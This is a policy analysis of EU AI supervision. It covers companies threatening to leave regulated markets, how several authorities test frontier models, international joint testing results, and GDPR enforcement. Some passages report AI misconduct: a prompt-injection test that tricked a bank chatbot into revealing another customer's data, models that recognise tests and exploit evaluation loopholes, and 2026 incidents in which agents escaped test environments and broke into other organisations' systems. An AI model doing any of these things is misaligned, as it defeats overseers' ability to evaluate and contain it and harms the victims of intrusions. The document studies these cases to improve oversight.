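The AI Act was not the main reason in any of these cases. That may be partly because its duties for general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025. The cases fit the earlier pattern in which laws written for other purposes have had the most effect on AI models.

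Delays can give regulators some of what they want. Before Google launched Bard in the EU, it gave users more information and more control over their data. But a delay also makes Europeans wait for a product that others already use, and it doesn't reduce any danger the model poses from outside the EU.

The Llama licence is odd because it made where a company is based matter again. It excluded companies with their main place of business in the EU, but it allowed people in the EU to use products that others had built with the models. The Danish firm therefore couldn't use the models to build its hiring tool, while a British competitor could build one with them and sell it in Copenhagen. The Danish firm could have got the licence by moving its headquarters to London, so Meta's contract created an incentive to leave the EU that the AI Act itself does not.

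Whether delaying a launch saves money depends on the product. Suppose a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover has a new feature that would earn €20 million in the EU in its first six months. Its lawyers estimate a 5% chance of a €600 million fine (3% of turnover) if it launches immediately, and almost no chance if it first spends six months checking the feature. The expected fine from launching immediately is €30 million, so waiting costs less. If the product were the company's main chatbot and would earn €500 million in those six months, launching immediately and paying for better lawyers would make more sense. These numbers are also invented, but the comparison may help explain why companies have tended to hold back features and secondary products rather than leave the market.

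### Large markets can export their rules

A large market with stricter rules can also lead companies to follow those rules elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" when the market is the EU. Companies want to sell there, and making one product that meets the strictest rules sometimes costs less than making several versions. If a looser version for the rest of the world would save a developer €10 million a year but cost €15 million a year to maintain, the developer would do better to apply the EU's rules everywhere.

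The effect should be stronger for models than for the products built on them, because a second frontier model costs far more than a regional version of a chatbot. For example, the objection form that OpenAI introduced after the Italian order in 2023 was available across Europe but not worldwide. The effect is also limited because a company can keep a single version of a model and refuse to license it in the strict market, as with the Llama licence.

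*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. The paper makes this claim about AI but acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. One review it cites found that those rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. If AI regulation has similarly small effects, companies have little reason to leave regulated markets, but they may not be drawn to them either.

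The banking evidence offers some support for Abiri. Houston and colleagues found that light rules attracted much more money to countries with advanced economies and strong legal protection for property and lenders. Light rules alone were not enough to attract large flows. Engineers, computing power and customers might matter to an AI company in the same way, and a lenient supervisor can't supply them.

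### Threats to leave

A company doesn't have to pay for a move before threatening one. A government usually can't see what the move would cost, so it can't easily tell a real warning from a bluff.

The best-known warning came from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later, with the draft law unchanged, he said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. Abiri cites a Reuters report of the warning when describing how companies use the fear of losing an AI race to argue against regulation.

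By February 2024 OpenAI had established its European headquarters in Dublin, although EU negotiators had agreed two months earlier to regulate general-purpose models. In July 2025 it said it would sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for makers of such models. Altman's warning had been conditional, though. He was worried that the Act would treat OpenAI's models as high-risk, and the final Act doesn't automatically do that, so OpenAI never had to make the choice he described. The threat may still have influenced lawmakers without being carried out, but the public record can't show how much.

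The move to Dublin did give OpenAI its first lead supervisor under data-protection law, the Irish authority. Until then, each national authority could act against the company on its own. American technology companies often choose Ireland partly for tax and language reasons, so the move alone doesn't show that OpenAI was looking for a lenient regulator.

European companies gave similar warnings. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, including some from Airbus, Siemens and Renault, signed an open letter saying that the draft Act could drive innovative companies abroad. The French developer Mistral, which had also lobbied against strict rules for models, stayed in Paris and raised €1.7 billion in September 2025. But one successful company's decision to stay is little evidence of whether other founders started their companies elsewhere.

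American states hear these warnings too. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California, where the attorney general was examining the company's restructuring plan. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave, and it was still based in San Francisco when it completed the restructuring in October.

Meta, by contrast, said in July 2024 that it would withhold its next image-processing models from the EU, and two months later it did. It also refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025 but kept selling its other products in Europe. Governments should therefore take a warning about a delayed feature or model more seriously than one about leaving, since withholding a product costs less and can be reversed.

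## When several authorities test the same model

A frontier developer can't choose who supervises its model in the EU, but more than one public body may want to test it. The Commission can test it under the AI Act, and government institutes in Britain, the United States and several other countries also test models. One authority may want changes to a model that another considers safe, but an additional authority may also find a danger that others missed.

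### How an evaluation reaches a verdict

Two competent teams evaluating the same model can make different decisions about what access to ask for, which tasks to set, what instructions and tools to give the model, how many attempts to allow, how to score the answers, and what score counts as dangerous.

Suppose the Commission and the British institute both test whether the American company's model can break into a computer network. The British team uses the same interface as ordinary customers, and the model refuses most of the tasks. The Commission's team gets a version without the usual safeguards, which completes most of them. Both results are correct, but the British team tested the safeguards, while the Commission's team tested what the model could do for someone who got around them. The teams may also have different versions of the underlying model. When the American and British institutes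 tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024, NIST (2024), the US standards agency that houses the American institute, warned that an updated version might give different results.

A set of classroom exercises will produce higher scores than a set that professionals find hard, and neither score directly measures how much damage a criminal could do with the model. Scores also depend on the instructions and tools the model is given. A model that can run code and see the results will usually get further than one that can only write advice, so a team that gives the model too little help will make it look safer than it is. Scoring leaves room for judgement too. If the model finds a password but never uses it, one team may record a failure and the other a partial success. Even if two teams agree on a score of 40%, they may still disagree about whether it means the model is dangerous.

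The number of attempts is the easiest choice to overlook. Take a model that solves a task in 20% of single attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

If both authorities consider a model dangerous once its success rate reaches 50%, the one that allows a single attempt will pass the model at 20%, and the one that allows five will fail it at 67%. A single extra attempt can change the result, since the model's success rate is 49% with three attempts and 59% with four.

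Which authority has the better test depends on the threat. A criminal who can easily keep trying, and can tell when an attack has worked, needs only one success, so the five-attempt figure is more realistic. If the first failure would set off an alarm, the single-attempt figure is more realistic.

The 67% also depends on the model having the same 20% chance on every task. A model that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest has the same average, but extra attempts wouldn't raise its score. If an authority publishes only an average, others therefore can't work out what the score would have been with a different number of attempts.

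Two authorities that make identical choices can still reach different conclusions by chance. If a model's true success rate is exactly at the threshold for being considered dangerous, two identical tests will disagree about half the time.

### What authorities can demand

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets it demand access to a general-purpose model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the computers that run it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The company must not impose limits that would materially impede a proper evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off any logging that would record the testers' activity. Otherwise, the company might see the test questions in its logs and train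 its next model to pass them.

The Commission can also appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with an AI company, and whether the expert has had a contract with any model maker in at least the previous 12 months. These links don't automatically disqualify anyone, but they could make recruitment harder, because developers are an obvious source of work for people who know how to test frontier models. The company whose model is being tested can object to the Commission's choice.

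The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act. An alarming test score would therefore not be enough by itself.

These rules are binding, but they cover only access and procedure. The Regulation doesn't specify which tasks to test, how many attempts to allow or what score should cause concern. The Act requires makers of models with systemic risk to use standardised protocols, but no EU standard defines them. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The first harmonised standard for high-risk AI systems, on quality management, was published only that month.

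The Commission instead points developers to its Code of Practice. The Code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, commits signatories to evaluations that are at least state of the art and make a serious effort to bring out everything the model can do. Signatories must use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is no more dangerous than a comparable one already on the market or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

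Companies can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did. Signing also gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would, because only a standard creates a presumption that the company has complied with the Act. The most detailed description of how to carry out the Act's mandatory evaluations is therefore voluntary.

British and American testing mostly depends on the developer's consent. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) explains that the British government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of frontier AI but had not yet done so when the paper was written. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House has completed a framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities, but that companies don't have to take part. A tester that relies on consent may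 find it awkward to publish a harsh result, because it will need the same company's cooperation for the next model.

According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), NIST also launched a platform in July 2026 that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data. Keeping the data secret would stop developers from training their models on the answers, but it would also stop other authorities from checking the questions for mistakes.

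### What joint tests have shown

Since 2024, an international network of AI institutes has organised comparisons of testing methods among nine national governments and the EU's AI Office. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published exercises by the network and notes that the United States did not take part in the last one, in July 2025. The institutes wanted to learn about testing rather than pass or fail models, so they set no threshold for judging a model dangerous.

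In the small pilot in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages. NIST acknowledges that some of these tests were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but the teams mainly wanted to see how their procedures differed, and they recorded settings such as the amount of randomness in the model's answers. According to *International joint testing exercise*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the third exercise, the earlier rounds had shown that small changes in method can greatly affect results.

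#### The language of the test

The second exercise, in February 2025, covered ten languages, and the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts for it. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports how two openly released models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, handled prompts about subjects such as crime and privacy. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English.

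The gap was much larger for one kind of test. The Japanese institute used prompts that try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, such as getting a bank's chatbot to reveal another customer's balance. Against one model, these attacks succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. If the threshold for failing were a 50% success rate, an authority in Tokyo testing in Japanese would have failed the model, while one in London testing in English would have passed it.

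Some test results differ between countries because their laws differ. Canadian testers found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense as a test of copyright violation in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. In most of Europe it lasts until the end of 2035, so two authorities could correctly give the same answer opposite grades.

#### Who does the scoring

Reading thousands of answers takes time, so the institutes also had another AI model grade them and compared its grades with those of human reviewers. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the human reviewers found 81 unacceptable, while the AI grader found only 41, all among the 81. An authority that relied on the AI grader would therefore report a failure rate of about 10%, while one that relied on human reviewers would report about 20%. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with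 a warning but then supplied the harmful information.

Human reviewers also disagreed with one another. The English and French answers about how an attacker might disable copyright protection were similar, but only the English reviewer thought the answer too vague to be useful to an attacker. Still, more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages reflected real differences in the answers rather than in the reviewers' judgement.

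The third exercise tested agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that scoring agents was harder still. In tests on fraud and leaks of private information, AI graders disagreed with humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. Some tasks had no agreed answer. For instance, reviewers had to decide whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

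Two national chapters of the same report give different pass rates for the same model in English, 57.1% in Canada's and 60% in France's. The difference may arise because one chapter left out the tasks that reviewers couldn't judge. For a model close to a risk threshold, how those tasks are counted could decide the result.

A model can also score well on safety because it is less capable. Agents were harder to hijack with hidden instructions in Farsi, which made them look safer. The Canadian testers thought this was because the agents were worse at following instructions and using tools in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

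#### Which settings changed the result

For the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two openly released models, which the report calls Model E and Model F. The teams used two sets of hacking puzzles that require finding a hidden piece of text. They started from shared settings, with ten attempts at each puzzle, then changed one setting at a time.

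| What the testers changed | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Set of puzzles | Model E solved 67.5% on the easier set (Intercode) and 10.5% on the harder one (Cybench); Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2% |
| Temperature (randomness of the model's output) | Model E's score on Intercode fell by 39% between the lowest and highest settings; Model F was much less sensitive |
| Instructions | Both models generally did best with the original instructions, but the effect was not statistically significant |
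| Tools | Removing one of the two main tools lowered scores slightly, and Model E struggled most without the command line |
| Limit on the amount of text a model could process | Doubling the limit made almost no difference |

The choice of puzzles mattered most by far. Randomness was the only other setting with a clear effect, and only for Model E. (The report's closing summary attributes the effect to Model F, but the detailed results point to Model E.) This suggests that if authorities agree on a set of tasks, moderate differences in the remaining settings often won't matter much.

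But an effect too small to be statistically significant can still change an authority's conclusion. On Intercode, Model E scored 67.5% with the original instructions, and 62.0% and 62.8% with the two alternatives. An authority with a danger threshold of 65% would have placed the model above it using the original instructions and below it using either alternative.

Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode puzzles in some of the ten attempts but not in others, and Model F did so for 45. For roughly half the puzzles, a single attempt might therefore have recorded either a success or a failure.

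The finding about text limits is the least likely to last. Model E often reached its limit by repeating itself, so raising the limit didn't help. Today's frontier models can work productively for much longer, and Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit could make a more capable model look weaker than it is.

#### Since 2025

The network has continued to compare methods. It met in Seoul in July 2026 and finished its first guide to best practice. Singapore and South Korea also ran a smaller joint test of how agents leak private data during ordinary use. That test followed up the third exercise, in which human and automated graders sometimes disagreed because they interpreted a task differently (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026).

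### Bank examiners who disagreed under the same rules

One supervisor can also be consistently stricter than another when both apply the same rules to the same company. The best evidence comes from American banks. State-licensed banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and the two take turns examining many of these banks. Both use the same scale, from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one close to failure, and the same criteria, such as capital, loan quality and management. *Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2014 study by the economists Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, compared the ratings that each side gave to the same bank.

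Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. The law fixed the rotation between federal and state examiners, so a weak bank couldn't arrange for the lenient examiner to come next, and regulatory arbitrage therefore doesn't explain the gap. Banks also reported worse loans, lower returns and higher capital ratios under federal examiners.

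In states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners, more banks failed and a smaller share repaid their government aid. The lenient examiners therefore seem to have missed or tolerated some real problems. But this is a correlation between states, and a weak state economy might both cause more failures and make examiners hesitate to add to the damage. The researchers found that the gap came partly from the different weight the two sides gave to local economic conditions and partly from differences in resources. They found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the banks.

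An equivalent arrangement in the EU would have the Danish and Maltese authorities take turns examining the same hiring tool. The AI Act doesn't require anything like it, so if Malta reported fewer breaches than Denmark, it would be hard to tell whether Maltese firms had better tools or a more lenient authority. Only the Commission examines models under the Act, so there is no second rating to compare with its own. The British and American institutes come closest to providing one, but they don't share a rating scale with the Commission.

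### When a second test is worth the cost

Testing takes skilled staff and a lot of computing power. In the third exercise, the common starting point alone required two models to attempt each of 119 puzzles ten times, or 2,380 runs. Each run could use up to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text), so the total could have reached almost six billion. The Commission's evaluation unit of 36 people would gain little by repeating a British test with the same tasks and settings, except to check for errors in how it was run.

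More tests also mean more false alarms. If a test has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a safe model dangerous, and ten authorities each run one independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If every authority that tests a model can block it, one mistaken authority is enough to block a safe model. Lenient certifiers create the opposite problem, because a dangerous product needs approval from only one of them. At present only the Commission could keep the American company's model off the EU market, so a British false alarm would cause embarrassment and extra work but not a ban.

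Adding a second authority can make oversight better at stopping dangerous models if either authority's alarm is enough, but worse if both must raise the alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each test misses a real danger 30% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If two independent authorities test the model and either alarm is enough to stop it, they will miss a danger only 9% of the time, but the false-alarm rate will rise to 9.75%. If both must raise the alarm, the false-alarm rate will fall to 0.25%, but they will fail to stop a dangerous model 51% of the time, compared with 30% for a single authority.

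These figures depend on the tests being independent, and often they won't be. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass the tests of ten authorities as easily as those of one.

When several authorities test a model with the same tasks, mistakes in those tasks affect all of their results. The instructions for one Intercode puzzle referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed all ten attempts at another puzzle, probably because the testing computer couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. Signs of such technical faults appeared in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. The models could still have solved many of these puzzles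 another way, but the faults may have made them look less capable, and therefore safer, than they were.

The testers found these faults by reading records of what the models had done. Another authority that ran the same puzzles and looked only at the scores would have confirmed the wrong answer, while one that wrote its own tasks might have got a higher score and investigated why. Accepting each other's results would save the authorities money but remove that check.

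But disagreement is useful only if somebody can explain it. If two authorities use different access, tasks, tools and scoring, they can't tell which of these caused the different results. The American and British institutes reached a sensible compromise when they tested o1, running their own tests but working together on the methods and on what the findings meant. Authorities could go further by running a small set of shared tasks with identical settings, then adding tasks of their own. Different results on the shared tasks would point to a mistake or to different versions of the model, and the added tasks might reveal a danger that the other authority hadn't thought of.

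Experts who test a model for the Commission must protect the company's secrets, so they may be unable to show British colleagues how they got a result. More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking developers to bring in several independent evaluators and let them explain where their conclusions differ. Governments would need similar permission to compare results in detail.

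The number of warnings needed to stop a model should depend on whether the developer can still correct a mistake. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can restrict or withdraw it later, so an authority can often wait for a second test. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone may have a copy and nobody can recall it. A single credible warning should therefore be enough to delay publication of the weights until another authority has checked.

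## How divided supervision can miss risks

Dividing supervision among several authorities can weaken it in three ways. Each authority may have too few specialists to notice a problem. One may notice a problem but never tell the authority that could act. Or several may know about a problem while each assumes another will deal with it. More staff would help with the first but do little about the other two.

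### One strong authority or three weaker ones

Suppose one well-staffed authority has a 60% chance of finding a fault in the Danish hiring tool that only a skilled tester would notice. If the same testers are split among three authorities, each authority is less likely to find the fault, but it goes undetected only if all three miss it. If each finds it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)³.

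| Arrangement | Chance that someone finds the fault |
|---|---|
| One authority at 60% | 60% |
| Three independent authorities at 30% each | 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% |
| Three independent authorities at 20% each | 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% |
| Three authorities at 30% each that all miss the same faults | 30% |

The break-even point is about 26% each, so three authorities do better than one if each keeps at least 44% of the large authority's skill. That may be realistic for checking paperwork, but less so for testing a complex AI system. Such testing may require a security expert, a statistician and expensive computers all at once, and a third of that team may find nothing.

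The last row is an extreme case, but authorities that use the same public tests and read the same company documents will miss some of the same faults. Suppose all three are unable to detect the same half of all faults, and each independently finds 60% of the other half. Each still finds 30% overall, but together they find only 47%.

These figures also assume that an authority always acts on what it finds or tells someone who will. If that happens only 70% of the time, each authority's effective rate falls from 30% to 21%. The combined rate falls from 66% to 51%, so poor communication alone would make three authorities worse than one.

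### How many specialists Europe has

The AI Office has grown since it opened in 2024, but the part that examines frontier models is still small. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, the German MEP Axel Voss (2024) wrote that the office had about 85 people, of whom around 30 worked on the AI Act. The following year, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported more than 125 staff, but no head of the safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Applications for the adviser's job closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced an appointment in July 2026.

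Counts of the safety unit's staff vary slightly. Before the enforcement powers began, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*). In late July Stan reported 36 people in the evaluation unit, which appears to be the same team. Two days later *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted a Commission official who put the number at 38 of the office's 145 staff. The latest figure, from a September *New York Times* article that Uuk summarised, is about 40. The differences probably reflect vacancies and counting methods, and the figures give no sign that the unit has grown much since it got its powers.

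Another 34 people work on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should focus its small enforcement staff on the few companies with the most capable models.

Much less is known about national authorities. The AI Act requires governments to report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' money and staff, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the reports, and there seems to be no public count of technical staff across the 27 countries. In June 2026, several countries had no such authority. If governments equally divided a team of 36 evaluators, the size of the Commission's, each country would get about 1.3 evaluators.

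Data protection offers a rough comparison. In 2020 the browser company Brave, which was campaigning for stronger enforcement, found that only five of Europe's 28 national data-protection authorities had more than ten technology specialists. The figure is old, but those authorities had already existed for decades, and most AI authorities are starting with less experience.

National authorities can get some expertise from the scientific panel. The rules for the panel, published on EUR-Lex, allow them to ask its independent experts for help with an investigation. The panel's 60 members have other jobs, and the requests go through the AI Office.

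### Data protection depends on a lead authority

The GDPR has the longest record of shared supervision of technology companies in Europe. As Marcelin explains, national authorities must co-operate in cross-border cases through the "one-stop shop". The authority in the country of a company's main EU office leads the investigation and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects a serious objection, the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit, makes a binding decision.

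Ireland's data protection authority is the lead GDPR supervisor for Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and, since 2024, OpenAI. An Austrian who complains about Facebook to the Austrian authority therefore relies mostly on officials in Dublin.

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian campaign group noyb filed complaints against Google and Facebook, arguing that both had forced users to accept the use of their data. Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions, so the French authority could handle that complaint alone, and it fined Google €50 million eight months later. The Facebook complaint went through Ireland and ended in a fine at the end of 2022, after 55 months. The cases were not identical, and the French authority didn't have to agree its decision with anyone else. Still, nearly four extra years is a long delay for a product that changes every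 few months.

#### The case against the Irish regulator

In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, counted 164 major cases that other countries had referred to Ireland and found 98% of them unresolved. That year, the European Parliament called on the Commission to take Ireland to court over its enforcement.

Other authorities also thought some of the Irish decisions too mild. By the end of 2023, the Board had settled nine disputes over draft decisions, and eight of the drafts were Irish. In several of those cases the fine rose sharply:

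| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach (2020) | €135,000 to €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, unclear information for users (2021) | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, legal basis for personalised advertising (2022) | €28 million to €36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, transfers of data to the United States (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

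Besides the size of the Facebook fine, the Irish authority and the Board disagreed about whether Meta's contract with users allowed it to process their data for advertising. The Irish draft had accepted Meta's argument that it did, but the Board rejected that argument. The Board also told the Irish authority to investigate Meta's use of sensitive data. The authority challenged that instruction in court and lost in January 2025.

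#### The Irish regulator's defence

The Irish Data Protection Commission disputed the campaigners' count. It said that by the end of 2021 it had concluded about two-thirds of the cross-border complaints it led, including many that the company and the complainant had settled. The campaigners wanted formal decisions, so the two sides were counting different things.

The regulator also argued that large companies challenge its decisions in court, so it could lose a whole case by rushing the procedure. Many of the questions were new, and consulting the other authorities takes time that a purely national case doesn't need. Ireland leads far more of the difficult cases than any other country, so it would have more disputes even if its judgement were no worse.

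The later record of Ireland's Data Protection Commission is better. It fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in 2025, and no other authority objected to either draft decision. It can also act quickly. In August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed within days to suspend the practice.

The critics have the stronger case on the early years, but the same record shows that the Board worked as a second check. If the Irish authority had been the only supervisor, Meta would have paid no fine for the data transfers.

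#### Authorities that acted alone

The GDPR has an emergency procedure for authorities that can't wait for the lead authority to act. They can impose measures on their own territory for up to three months and ask the Board to extend them to the rest of Europe.

Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, used this procedure against Meta in July 2023. It banned personalised advertising without valid consent on Facebook and Instagram, and from August it fined the company a million kroner a day for ignoring the ban. In October the Board told Ireland to extend the ban across Europe. Norway's small authority secured this decision in about three and a half months, although it relied heavily on Ireland's five-year examination of the same practice.

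The German city-state of Hamburg banned Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data in May 2021, but the European Data Protection Board saw no urgency and refused to extend the ban, so Facebook's practice didn't change elsewhere. By contrast, the Italian order against ChatGPT changed how OpenAI treated people across Europe, because in 2023 there was no lead authority to which Italy had to defer.

France also got around the system by using the EU's separate rules on cookies, which have no lead authority. Its regulator fined Google and Facebook a total of €210 million at the turn of 2022 without waiting for Ireland.

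#### Deadlines from 2027

In late 2025 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 on cross-border procedure. From April 2027 a lead authority will normally have 15 months for an investigation, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. It must also send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues, so that they can raise disagreements before it has spent years investigating the wrong question.

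Even with the full extension, the Facebook case would have had to finish in about half the time it took. But the regulation doesn't change how the lead authority is chosen, and a deadline doesn't give an authority the staff to meet it. noyb objected that the new procedure was too complicated and the deadlines too generous. Nobody can test either side's view until the first cases under the new rules have finished.

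### The 2026 requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Act avoids the problem of a slow home authority for frontier models by having the Commission supervise them. The first serious test of this arrangement came in summer 2026, when AI agents got out of test environments at both OpenAI and Anthropic. They broke into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

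Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, a week earlier than the date Mills gave. Mätzler adds that makers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that these safety requests went only to some developers of the most advanced models, while more than 30 companies got questions about copyright. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, what access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

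By 9 October, the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. On the same day, the scientific panel held a special meeting on models escaping control and on how well people can still monitor them, according to the Commission.

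Uuk reported in November that the Commission had asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission would say only that it was assessing the replies. About five months after the first incident, it had moved faster than Ireland did on Facebook but had not yet opened a formal case.

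The Commission may have no case, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the question as whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment at all. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks, but some lawyers doubt that it can. If the lawyers are right, divided supervision did not cause this gap, because a single supervisor with unlimited staff would face the same exemption.

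### What a national authority could have learned

A national AI authority had no power to send similar questions about the models. It could have asked the Commission to act, raised the matter in the AI Board or waited for press reports. It couldn't count on getting an incident report from the developer.

The AI Office doesn't receive a formal report of every incident either. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, though the office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

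Other national bodies might have learned more than the AI authority. A hacked company in the EU generally has 72 hours to tell its national data-protection authority if the intruder may have reached personal data. Hospitals, energy companies and other important organisations must also warn national cybersecurity authorities, normally within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident. The police may also hear about the attack.

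The victim reports to one set of authorities and the developer to another. A cybersecurity agency in Madrid might know that an intruder had entered a hospital's network but not that it was an AI agent, while the AI Office might know that an agent had escaped in California but not where it went. Connecting the two could take weeks unless somebody compares the reports. In the autumn, the Commission was still asking the companies whether the summer's incidents had affected EU organisations, which suggests that reports from the European side had not fully answered the question.

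A national authority could still have responded to the damage by helping a hacked organisation secure its network or investigating whether the organisation had protected its customers' data. Prosecutors could have investigated whether anyone had broken national law. None of this would have established whether the developer's test environment was good enough, which the AI Office needed to know.

### Applications that fall between the two levels

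The incidents involved models that their developers controlled. A similar failure could be harder to trace in a product that someone else has built.

Suppose the Danish firm also uses the American company's model in an agent that orders office supplies, and the agent gets into a supplier's computer system without permission. The agent isn't a high-risk system, so the Danish firm has no duty under the AI Act to report a serious incident. The American company does have to report serious incidents involving its model, but it may never hear about this one. If the Danish firm runs a downloaded copy of a model on its own computers, the developer almost certainly won't hear about it. The Danish authority could investigate an AI system that endangers people's rights or safety, but someone would have to tell it about the incident first.

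If the American company updates its model and the hiring tool starts to reject older applicants more often, the Danish firm may blame the update. The Danish authority can examine the tool and ask the AI Office for information about the model. The AI Office may reply that the model works as documented and that the firm should have tested the tool again. Each regulator has a reasonable argument for leaving the case to the other, while the tool continues to reject older applicants more often.

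The applicants may not know where to complain. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office has an online tool for complaints about the AI systems it supervises, while national authorities handle most others. To choose correctly, a rejected applicant would have to know whether the company that made the tool, or one in the same group, had also developed the model, and few employers would mention this in a rejection letter.

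Divided supervision is a problem even within the Commission. It has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, so one team examines risks from the service and the AI Office examines the model. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface whose work Uuk summarises, wants the two teams to connect their risk assessments. A commissioner can tell these teams to talk to each other because they work for the same institution, but nobody has that authority over both a Danish agency and the AI Office.

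### A single supervisor can fail too

Giving all the work to the Commission removes the gaps between authorities but makes oversight depend on one institution. If the Commission finds 60% of serious faults, the other 40% go undetected, because nobody else in the EU has the power to look for them. A second, independent authority that finds only 20% of serious faults would raise the total to 68%. Even a fairly weak second check can therefore be useful, provided the first authority keeps its staff.

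The current checks on developers are also less independent than they look. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that developers partly set their own criteria for what counts as safe and when they have tested enough, and don't have to disclose these choices as decisions. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk describes, calls for the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about things like computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare. Adding national authorities that read the same declarations would not help much with either problem.

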